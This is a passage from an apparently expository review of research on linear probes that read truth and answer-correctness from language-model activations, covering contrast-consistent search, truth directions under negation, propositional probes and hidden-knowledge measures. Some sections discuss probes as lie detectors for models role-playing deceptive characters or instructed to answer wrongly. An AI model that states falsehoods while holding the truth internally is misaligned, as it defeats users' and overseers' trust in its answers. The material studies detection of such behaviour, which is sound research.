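| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

(The average leaves out a sixth model, T0, because its training had included nine of the ten datasets.)

The average gain of four points would be about two points without T5. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for zero-shot answers. The directions also carried over between tasks. A readout fitted only to Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 per cent across the datasets, so it can't have learned only which label is more common in one of them.

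A simpler method did almost as well. Burns and colleagues took the difference between the two adjusted activations for each question, found the first principal component of those differences and split the questions at zero along it. Accuracy averaged 70.1 per cent, which suggests that it comes mostly from the paired texts and that the particular loss adds little.

CCS was meant to recover the right answer even when the model's output is wrong. To test this, the researchers put several wrongly answered questions in front of each prompt, expecting the models to imitate the errors. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS's rose from 82.1 to 83.8. This evidence is weaker than it looks because correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so UnifiedQA may simply have done badly on an unfamiliar kind of text. The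 CCS readout also used activations from UnifiedQA's encoder. When it used activations from the decoder, which writes the answer, the wrongly answered questions lowered its accuracy from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent.

### Other features that satisfy the loss

Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, objected that features other than truth also satisfy the CCS loss. For example, a readout could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions that mention an animal, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for all others. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero even though the probabilities don't depend on which answers are true. The same applies to any property that divides the questions into two groups, provided the activations contain it in a form that a linear readout can use. The loss does not favour truth over such a property.

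Levinstein and Herrmann make the same point with probabilities. For any property P,

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

so "true and commonly believed" is just as consistent as "true". More rules of probability would exclude some alternatives but not single out truth. As *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) puts the problem, subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, and CCS then takes for granted that the next most prominent one is knowledge.

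This assumption failed in Levinstein and Herrmann's own experiment. They applied CCS to LLaMA 30B, using simple statements such as "The earth orbits the sun" and their negations. The loss fell to between 0.003 and 0.013, but accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent. The readout at the last layer had learned to detect the negation, giving an average probability of 0.968 to statements without one and 0.035 to statements with one.

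Those figures come from a small neural network, which can separate the two groups with a curved boundary. A linear readout could not easily have separated them, because once each group's average is subtracted, any weighted sum gives both groups the same average score. Still, Levinstein and Herrmann tried many variants and found similar accuracy throughout.

CCS does work on some pairs of this kind. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, applied it to statements and their negations in Llama-3-8B. Its accuracy averaged 82.3 per cent on topics left out of the training data, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points between runs. Researchers can't tell from a low loss whether a given run has succeeded, so they have to check the answers against labels.

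### Labelled statements and the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann describe a 2023 experiment by Azaria and Mitchell, who used labels from the start. Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. They ran the statements through OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, trained a classifier on the activations for five of the topics, and tested it on the sixth. The classifier was a neural network with four layers, not a linear readout. When Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt it for LLaMA 30B, it was right on 69 to 88 per cent of statements, depending on the topic and the LLaMA layer.

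Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, fitted probes to attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Only some heads were strongly related to truthfulness. The researchers ranked the heads by probe accuracy, then pushed the activations of the best ones in the truthful direction while the model was answering. Their probes dealt with truthful answers to questions rather than statements that the model only reads.

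The simplest test of a truth readout is to add "not" to a statement, which should reverse the readout's answer. Levinstein and Herrmann did this with the statements about scientific facts.

| Layer (of 60) | Plain facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

The probes in the first two columns of scores were trained only on plain statements about other topics, and they did worse than chance on negated facts. If the word "not" had no effect on their output, they would have been right about 18 per cent of the time, so it did have an effect, but not the right one. For the last column, the training data included the plain version of every test statement and 550 negated statements about companies, but the probes still did only slightly better than chance.

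Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the classifier had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not beyond it. A classifier that detected "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" or "accepted by the scientific community" would have scored high on the original test. They doubt that better data can rule out all such alternatives, because researchers can label only statements whose truth is beyond dispute, which excludes "France is hexagonal" and contested claims about the minimum wage.

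### Cities, numbers and Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark responded to the criticism by building simpler and more varied datasets. Each dataset uses a fixed template, so its statements differ in little except whether they are true.

| Dataset | Example | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of Baghdad is in China." (false) | 1,496 |
| Spanish words | "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'." (false) | 354 |
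| Larger than | "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." (false) | 1,980 |
| Smaller than | the same, with *smaller* | 1,980 |
| Two cities with "and" | "It is the case both that … and that …" | 1,500 |
| Two cities with "or" | "It is the case either that … or that …" | 1,500 |

There are also negated versions of the first two, and three collections of less tidy statements from earlier work. The design removes several clues that a probe could exploit. False statements name each country about as often as true ones do, so a probe can't use *China* at the end of a sentence to judge whether the sentence is true. In the "and" dataset, each half of a statement is independently true with probability 1/√2, or about 71 per cent, so half of the whole statements are true.

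Negation also helps to distinguish truth from probable text. LLaMA-2-70B assigns much higher probabilities to the true statements about cities than to the false ones (a correlation of 0.85 between truth and log probability). For the negated statements the correlation is −0.63, because the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still *France*, which makes the statement false. The correlations are stronger for the statements about Spanish words, at 0.95 without "not" and −0.89 with it.

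To compare truth with probability directly, Marks and Tegmark built another dataset from ordinary text that states no facts. Each passage ended in either a model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely. A probe trained to tell these endings apart worked well on the Spanish words but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements are improbable. So the model's activations contain information about truth that a probe for probability does not capture.

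Probes for truth transferred widely in the larger models. A probe trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements correctly classified more than 95 per cent of the Spanish statements in both the 13-billion and the 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, whichever fitting method the researchers used. The two datasets share no topic and very little wording. Training on city statements and their negations also gave better transfer than training on city statements alone, mainly because the probe then worked on other negated statements.

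Difference of means transferred about as well as logistic regression in the two larger models, but less well in the smallest, which has 7 billion parameters. The models also represented number comparisons differently depending on their size. In the smallest model, the comparisons clustered by surface features such as the word *eighty*. In the middle one, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller" comparisons, as if the model represented something like the size of the first number relative to the second. In the largest one, they separated in the same direction. Marks and Tegmark take this as evidence that larger models represent truth more abstractly, though they studied only one family of models.

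### Pushing the verdict the other way

When Marks and Tegmark pushed activations towards "true" to see whether the output would change, they gave the model two Spanish statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new statement and the words "This statement is:". While the model processed the new statement, they added the probe's direction to the activations at its last word and full stop, the positions that their patching experiment had picked out. They scaled each direction so that, by the probe's own score, it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. The effect is 0 for no change and 1 for a complete reversal:

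effect = (D_changed − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus the average probability of "FALSE". D_false and D_true come from ordinary false and true statements, and D_changed comes from false statements with the altered activations. Suppose D is −0.6 for false statements and +0.6 for true ones. If the change raises the false statements to +0.3, the effect is 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75, and the model now leans towards calling them true.

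| Probe trained on | Logistic, 13B | Difference of means, 13B | Logistic, 70B | Difference of means, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Larger than | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Larger than and smaller than | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

Pushing true statements towards "false" worked better still in the largest model, where the effects of the truth probes ranged from 0.89 to 1.03.

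The last row makes it harder to say what the direction represents. The difference of means between likely and unlikely text classifies truth poorly, yet adding it changed the verdict nearly as much as adding the city direction in the 13-billion-parameter model, and more in the 70-billion-parameter model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and probability are so strongly correlated for Spanish words. If so, the experiment can't distinguish a direction for truth from one for plausible text. Repeating it on negated Spanish statements, where truth and probability are negatively correlated, would be a stricter test.

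Accuracy also predicted effect poorly. The probe trained on both number comparisons classified the Spanish statements better than the probe trained on "larger than" alone, but in the 13-billion-parameter model its difference of means had an effect of only 0.26, compared with 0.71 for the "larger than" probe. Marks and Tegmark have no explanation for this.

### A second direction that flips with "not"

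Marks and Tegmark had found that a probe needs negated examples in order to handle negation, but not why. One possibility was that the model has one truth direction for plain statements and a different one for negated statements. Bürger and colleagues proposed a neater description, in which every statement involves the same two directions. One, t_G, always points from false to true. The other, t_P, points from false to true in plain statements and from true to false in negated ones. An activation is then approximately

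average for the topic + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones.

| Statement | τ | p | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Japan. | −1 | +1 | −t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in Japan. | +1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | −t_G + t_P |

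This accounts for the failure on negation. Someone who fits a difference of means to plain statements gets a multiple of t_G + t_P. On that direction, the gap between true and false negated statements is proportional to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe also works on negated statements. If they are equally long, it can't separate true negated statements from false ones, and if t_P is longer, it gets them backwards.

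Bürger and colleagues fitted both directions by least squares to activations from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using six topics in plain and negated form. They used layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their scatter. On a topic left out of the fitting, t_G classified both plain and negated statements accurately. As the equation predicts, t_P was accurate on plain statements but almost always wrong on negated ones. True and false number comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", separated along t_G only. The same structure appeared in Gemma-7B and LLaMA-2-13B.

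Two directions seemed to be enough to separate true statements from false ones in general. A principal component analysis of the differences between true and false statements gave one large component for plain statements and two when the analysis included negated ones. Adding statements with "and" or "or" did not produce a third. But after the researchers removed both directions, a probe could still separate true statements about cities from false ones, presumably by using features that correlate with truth only for cities.

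Using the two directions improved accuracy on some kinds of statement but not others. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier that uses a statement's position along t_G and a second number for whether it contains a negation. It was right 93.9 per cent of the time on new topics, but ordinary logistic regression trained on the same mixture of plain and negated statements was right 94.5 per cent of the time. The mixed training data is evidently what solves the negation problem on familiar kinds of statement. The new classifier did better on statements with "and" or "or", which the training data left out, scoring 75.1 per cent against 70.2 per cent for logistic regression.

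### How the directions change from layer to layer

The formula for the gap depends on the lengths of t_G and t_P, which can vary between layers. Poulis and colleagues measured them at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the share of the truth-related variation that lies along each direction.

| Layer | Along t_P | Along t_G | Predicted result of a plain-statement probe on negated statements |
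|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.1 | reversed |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | no separation |
| Middle layers | shrinking | larger | correct |

Variation grows with the square of a direction's length, so we can use these shares directly in the formula to get the predictions in the last column. These predictions agree with the reversal that Poulis and colleagues observed at layers 4 to 10 and with the probe's recovery in the middle layers.

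Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, though they did not measure the two directions. In early layers, the direction from false to true statements about cities was opposite for plain and negated sentences. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and later still they pointed the same way. Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers record something like close association, and that a feature closer to truth becomes prominent only later. *Paris* and *France* are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so association goes with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

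On this evidence, Poulis and colleagues argue that the two equally strong directions at layer 12 are a stage in the model's processing and not a general property of how models represent truth. This narrows Bürger and colleagues' claim without overturning it, since t_G is the direction that grows. But a truth probe fitted to an early layer of this model is likely to detect association instead.

The choice of layer doesn't explain every failure on negation. Levinstein and Herrmann read layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model, where t_G should already dominate if LLaMA 30B develops in the same way. Their classifier was a neural network, and their statements were more varied and sometimes ambiguous. Either difference may have made it easier for the classifier to learn something other than truth.

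### Counting, arithmetic and instructions

A city's country is a fact that the model can look up. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements whose truth the model has to work out, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." The probe did almost perfectly with two cities, probably because the model can check two facts without counting. It began to do worse with three. On five-city statements, a probe fitted to statements of that length had an AUROC of 0.82, while one fitted to two-city statements had only 0.57. With six cities and two countries to count, true and false statements overlapped almost completely.

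Arithmetic followed the same pattern. At layer 25, a probe could separate correct from incorrect equations when they had one operation, but the two classes overlapped more as the number of operations rose to two and then three, as in "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13". A probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on those with three.

Scores may decline because the model can't do the harder problems, in which case its activations would contain no correct verdict to find. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the model's own answers to these problems. Other possible causes are that they read only the last token, while intermediate results may be at other tokens, and that their harder statements are longer. For five cities, the AUROC of 0.82 shows that some information about the count reaches the last token. On that task at least, the poor transfer from the easier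 version is therefore due to the direction learned there, not to the model lacking any information about the count.

Transfer in the other direction was surprisingly good. A probe trained only on one-operation arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three kinds of simple city statement (plain, negated and joined by "and"). Associations between cities and countries do not easily explain this result, because equations contain neither. It is some of the best evidence that the later layers of this model have a direction for correctness shared across subjects.

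The truth direction depends on the task given in the prompt. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with prompts that put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For the simple city statements, the truth directions for the two kinds of prompt were nearly at right angles. At certain layers, probes for bare statements were much less accurate on the prompts with instructions. Directions for differently worded instructions were closely aligned, so the presence of an instruction seems to matter more than its wording. The researchers got consistent results when they replaced the final colon with a full stop, as in the bare statements.

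With an instruction, the arithmetic probe's average AUROC on city statements rose from 0.96 to 1.0, and a probe for two-operation arithmetic reached 0.96. The model may represent correctness more uniformly when it has to judge it, and may be less likely to compute whether a sentence is true when it only has to read it. Instructions didn't make the probes work on the harder counting and arithmetic problems.

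### Premises, roles and kinds of truth

So far, each statement has appeared alone or after a neutral instruction. In ordinary text, earlier sentences can change whether a statement is true. For example, "The bakery is open" should count as false if it comes right after "Every shop in the street is closed."

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how such premises affect truth probes by putting supporting or contradicting sentences, some of them negated, before a statement and measuring how far the probe's score moved. The scores generally changed with the context, but often also with context that should have made no difference. These errors varied with the layer, the model and the data. They also moved the premise's activation along the truth direction to see whether the later statement's position on that direction would shift too. They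 conclude that these directions are one of the ways the model carries information from the premise to the statement. If so, the model uses these directions in drawing inferences, though they are not a fixed record of what is true in the world.

Role-play creates a different difficulty because a model may say something false that fits its character. Bürger and colleagues tested their classifier on 26 scenarios in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct plays someone who may or may not have a reason to lie, such as an estate agent selling a house with termites. The classifier was right on 95 per cent of 104 clear-cut replies, compared with 79 per cent for logistic regression. The researchers also report evidence that it detected lies and not just reasons to lie.

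A larger test, with Bürger among its authors, was less favourable. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models that were playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes from earlier work failed to flag the falsehoods. The failures were worst when the correct and incorrect answers came under the same character prompt, which is a harder test because the probe can't succeed by recognising the character. The researchers argue that lie detectors need training data in which truth isn't correlated with other features such as the character being played.

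Poulis and colleagues summarise several other recent studies on the limits of transfer between subjects. Bao and colleagues (2025) found that truth directions carried over well to simple logical variations of a statement, but less well to broad question sets such as MMLU and TriviaQA. Haller and colleagues (2025) found that probes were fragile when statements were reworded to look less like familiar text. Ying and colleagues (2026) compared empirical, logical and fictional truth and found that a direction for one kind may not transfer to another. They propose that models have a range of truth directions, some general and some specific to one kind. This would fit both the arithmetic probe that works on cities and the features that separate true from false only within a single topic.

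Training a probe on more varied data makes it more general. In a 2024 study by Junteng Liu and colleagues, probes trained on one task failed on others, but transfer improved when the researchers trained on more than 40 datasets. Adding negated city statements to the training data had the same effect on a smaller scale. In each case, the added examples break a link between truth and some other feature, so the probe can no longer rely on that feature.

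## When the readout and the model's own answer differ

Truth probes usually score statements that researchers have written, but a readout can also be compared with the model's own answer to the same question. The two often differ. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a talk on such cases, describes a common pattern in which the model answers about 70 per cent of questions correctly and a probe on its activations gets about 75 per cent right. The 5-point gap is a net difference. The probe could correct the model on 15 per cent of the questions and get wrong another 10 per cent that the model had answered correctly, so the gap doesn't establish that the model holds the right answer but outputs a wrong one on 5 per cent of the questions.

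The readout also has the advantage of labelled examples. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) fitted linear readouts to a few dozen examples, and they often estimated statistics more accurately than the model's written answers, especially less common statistics. The activations may contain figures that the model fails to write. Or they may only record roughly how rich or large a place is, and the readout learns from the labels to convert this into the statistic, much as a readout can predict a country's telephone calling code from its location. The readouts were sometimes more accurate even without labels for the statistic being estimated, but they could have learned much the same conversion from labels for related statistics.

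### Who does what in a short text

A gap between the readout and the model's answer is easier to interpret when the prompt states the facts, because we then know what information the model was given. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used short texts about two people. Their method decodes WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist) from "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." It finds the names and jobs separately, then matches each name to its job.

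One linear probe finds names, and others find jobs, countries and foods. The direction for a job such as *nurse* is the average activation for that job minus the average over all jobs. At each token, the job probe picks the job whose direction has the largest dot product with the activation, or no job if every product is below a threshold.

Matching the words relies on an earlier finding by Feng and Steinhardt, that the activation at such a word is roughly a sum of two parts:

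activation at *Greg* ≈ part for Greg + binding part for the first person

activation at *nurse* ≈ part for nurse + binding part for the first person

Swapping the binding parts of Greg and Laura makes the model answer as if Greg were the physicist. To find the directions that contain these parts, Feng and colleagues first moved both people's binding parts to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess which attribute went with which name. They then added a vector *x* to the first name and a vector *y* to the first attribute, subtracted the same vectors from the second pair, and measured the average probability of the right answer, F(x, y). It starts at about 0.5 and rises when *x* and *y* restore the match. The table of second derivatives

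H = ∂²F / ∂x∂y

therefore records which directions in a name's activation work together with which directions in an attribute's. The strongest 50 directions, out of 5,120, were enough to swap the bindings. The method assigns each job to the name whose activation matches it best within those 50.

The model was Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 tuned to follow instructions. Each text gave the country, job and favourite food of two people, six facts in all. The researchers fitted the probes only to template sentences, then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the templates as short stories and translate the stories into Spanish. In the table, overlap is the number of facts that appear in both the decoded list and the true list, divided by the number that appear in either. A list with one wrong fact out of six scores 5/7, or 0.71.

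| Text | Probes: all six facts right | Probes: overlap | Asking the model: all six right | Asking the model: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stories | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Stories in Spanish | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |
| Stories, told to answer the opposite | 55% | 0.90 | 4% | 0.48 |
| Stories in Spanish, told to answer the opposite | 24% | 0.76 | 6% | 0.51 |
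| Stories in Spanish, model trained to answer wrongly | 9% | 0.68 | 0% | 0.00 |

On ordinary texts, asking the model worked at least as well as reading its activations. Part of the loss in Spanish came from the first step, where the food probe found the right foods in only 58 per cent of the translations.

The instruction "Always answer the opposite" made the model's answers much less accurate but barely affected the probes. It changed the output far more than the misleading examples did in the test of contrast-consistent search. The result is not very surprising, since a model probably has to work out the correct answer before it can give the opposite. But it is good evidence that these probes do more than predict the model's reply.

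The gender-bias test gave a weaker result. The texts stated the gender of two people in stereotyped jobs, sometimes against the stereotype, as with a male nurse and a female CEO. Feng and colleagues asked the model for the CEO's gender, and separately used a probe to check whether *CEO* matched *male* or *female* better in the binding directions. According to the paper's abstract, the decoded facts remained faithful to the text. According to its results section, however, both methods did worse on texts that went against the stereotype, though the probe was significantly less biased than the model's answers. The researchers infer that bias enters both when the model links a job to a gender and when it answers.

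The method may not extend easily to longer texts. With three people, the binding score did not clearly separate the second person from the third, and it partly reflected word order.

### Whether an answer is right

Another kind of readout predicts whether the model's own answer is correct, without identifying the right answer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) collected free-form answers from four Mistral and Llama 3 models to questions from ten datasets, marked them as right or wrong, and fitted linear probes to the activations. The probes worked best on activations at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives AUROC for Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia, Winobias (a test of gender stereotypes in understanding pronouns) and maths.

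| Method | Trivia | Winobias | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest output score among the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Asking the model whether the answer is true | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the end of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The advantage was sometimes smaller. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the probe at the answer scored 0.83 on trivia, against 0.79 for the lowest output score.

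The probe at the end of the question predicts surprisingly well whether the model will answer correctly, given that the model hasn't written anything yet. Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found the same in three model families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their probes, trained on general trivia questions, also predicted success on other sets of knowledge questions. Such a probe can only use the question and whatever the model has retrieved about it, so some of its success may come from recognising easy questions.

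Orgad and colleagues also tested each probe on the other nine datasets. Most scores were above 0.5, but their measure cannot fall below 0.5 because it counts a reversed ranking as a success. A better comparison is with the method based on output scores alone, which the probes rarely outscored. The exceptions were mostly between tasks that need similar skills. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions, and among three tests of common sense and inference. The researchers conclude that models have several separate representations of correctness, which fits the mixed transfer of truth probes between subjects.

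They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This improved accuracy on all three tasks in the table. The gain was 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model only occasionally produced the right answer. These groups have the most room for improvement because the model's usual answer is mostly wrong. The probe added very little on questions the model mostly got right.

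### Ranking the answers to one question

A probe that only recognises easy questions gives every answer to a question the same score, so it can't rank them. This is the main strength of the method in Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They collect correct and incorrect answers to one question, form every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer, and define knowledge as

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

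The definition works with any way of scoring answers. External scores use only the probabilities the model gives to output tokens, while internal scores can use activations. The paper defines a model as having hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score.

Their example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows how Gemma-2-9B scored six possible answers, two of them correct.

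| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

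The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, but its highest score is below 0.5, so it would reject every answer if used as a yes-or-no classifier with that cutoff. K measures only whether the ranking is right, so the low scores don't affect it.

The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and another language model graded them. The probe was a logistic regression on the activations for a question followed by an answer. No person or object in its training questions appeared in the test questions, so the probe could not succeed by memorising facts from the labels.

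Averaged over three models, K was 40 per cent higher with the probe than with the best external score (for example, 0.70 rather than 0.50). The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma-2-9B, 48 per cent for Mistral-7B and 14 per cent for Llama-3-8B. In Qwen3-32B, with 200 samples per question, it was 12.5 per cent. The best external score always came from showing the model an answer and asking whether it was true. Without that method, Llama's gap would have been considerably larger, so the amount of hidden knowledge depends partly on how the model is asked.

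For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers added the right answer by hand, and the probe ranked it above every wrong one for 9 per cent of all questions. This fell to 7.2 per cent when they counted only cases where the model gave the right answer a probability below 0.01. Some of these successes may be luck, especially where the model had produced only a few different wrong answers. Adding a plausible wrong answer that the model had also never produced would show how often the probe ranks such an answer first by chance.

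The gap is much smaller when measured by the number of correct answers. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2 per cent of the time. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probability raised this to 22.3 per cent, and choosing the one the probe ranked first raised it to 23.7 per cent. Picking a correct answer whenever the sample contained one would have raised it to 44.3 per cent, so the probe failed to pick an available correct answer for many questions. When a correct answer was added to the samples that lacked one, the probe reached 32.0 per cent.

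### A correctness direction and its baseline

The choice of external score matters even more in *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026), whose first version reported some of the largest gaps of this kind. For each of 50 questions, the researchers subtracted the average activation after the wrong answers from the activation after the correct one. They averaged these differences to get a direction, then answered new multiple-choice questions by picking the option whose activation lay furthest along it.

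| Model | Science questions: output probability | Science questions: direction | TruthfulQA: output probability | TruthfulQA: direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 48% | 80.0% | 39.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 59.0% | 28.7% | 80.4% |

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. These scores came from a separate direction fitted to TruthfulQA examples. The science direction helped much less on these questions, and in most of the five models the directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles to each other.

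The paper is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which is close to the opposite of its original claim. The first version already gave reasons for doubt. Its baseline was the average log probability of the words in each option. This measures how likely the model is to write those words after the question, and the highest-scoring option can differ from the one the model would choose if it saw them all. The large gains may therefore come more from this way of scoring than from knowledge that the model fails to express. The advantage also disappeared when the model wrote its own answers. On trivia questions, using the science direction to choose among five generated answers gave 35.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 36.0 per cent for the model's ordinary answer. Armstrong and colleagues attributed this to the different format of the answers.

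### Comparing with the output and with other models

Several studies have measured how much activations add to simpler information. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) found that controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed an average of 60.3 per cent of the probe signal across 14 models. The remainder depended on the model's architecture and training. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to an error predictor that already used the output. This raised AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a second task, about whether certain identifiers exist in a database, the gains were 0.004 or less, but the predictor was already almost perfect without activations.

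In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved the prediction of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, which is within the variation between test runs. The paper argues that this should be expected because correctness is a relation between the answer and the world, which a model need not represent. By contrast, the model itself decides whether to refuse a question, so its activations must contain that decision.

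If Llama's activations contain private information about whether Llama will answer correctly, a probe on them should predict this better than a probe on Qwen's activations. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used three sets of factual questions and two of maths questions, and read the activations at the end of each question.

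On the full test sets, probes on a model's own activations were generally no better at predicting its success than probes on another model. Probes on another model did about as well for two of the three models on factual questions, and as well for all three on maths. This is partly because the models tend to succeed on the same questions. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of the factual questions and 75 per cent of the maths, so evidence that Qwen will succeed is also good evidence that Llama will.

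To remove this overlap, Ashuach and colleagues kept the same probes but tested them only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. A model's own activations then had a significant advantage of about 5 per cent on factual questions in all nine combinations of model and dataset. They still had no advantage in maths. The factual advantage grew from the early and middle layers onwards, as one would expect if it comes from retrieving facts that only one of the models has stored.

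This selection also makes the test harder for the other model's probe, because on these questions any information in Qwen's activations about Qwen's own success is misleading about Llama's. So the advantage is good evidence that the target model's activations contain some private information, but its size probably overstates how much. The experiment doesn't contradict *Inside-Out*, whose probes read the activations after a proposed answer and compare answers to the same question, which probes at the end of the question cannot do.

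### Recall and truth

On factual questions, the internal signal could mean only that the model has retrieved something, whether or not it is right. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Barack Obama, whose name often occurs near *Chicago*. A model that relies on this association correctly completes a sentence about a city where Obama studied, but it may also answer "Chicago" when the sentence is about his birthplace. If the same process produces both answers, the activations may be similar.

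They ran 12,293 prompts of this kind through LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. To divide the wrong answers into two groups, they blocked the flow of information from the name to later tokens and measured how much the model's output changed. If it changed more than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, meaning it relied on what the model had learned about the person or thing. They called the other errors unassociated. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The table shows the AUROC for telling each kind of error from correct answers.

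| Method | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether the answer is true. The results support this qualified claim. Probes detect unassociated errors well, but the subject's popularity also predicts them well, without using activations. On associated errors, the last-token probe is unreliable but clearly better than guessing, while the output probability is useless. The activations therefore contain some information about correctness that the output probability lacks.

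The grouping exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because associated errors are defined as those that depend on the name as strongly as correct answers do. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that changing the activations at the name or at the last token also affected associated errors and correct answers similarly.

Associated errors are more common for well-known subjects. In LLaMA they made up about 30 per cent of errors on the most popular subjects and 1 per cent on the least popular. A detector tested mainly on obscure facts will therefore look better than it would on the subjects people ask about most. Training LLaMA to refuse also worked less well for associated errors. It then refused 82 per cent of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 33 per cent of those that had led to associated ones.

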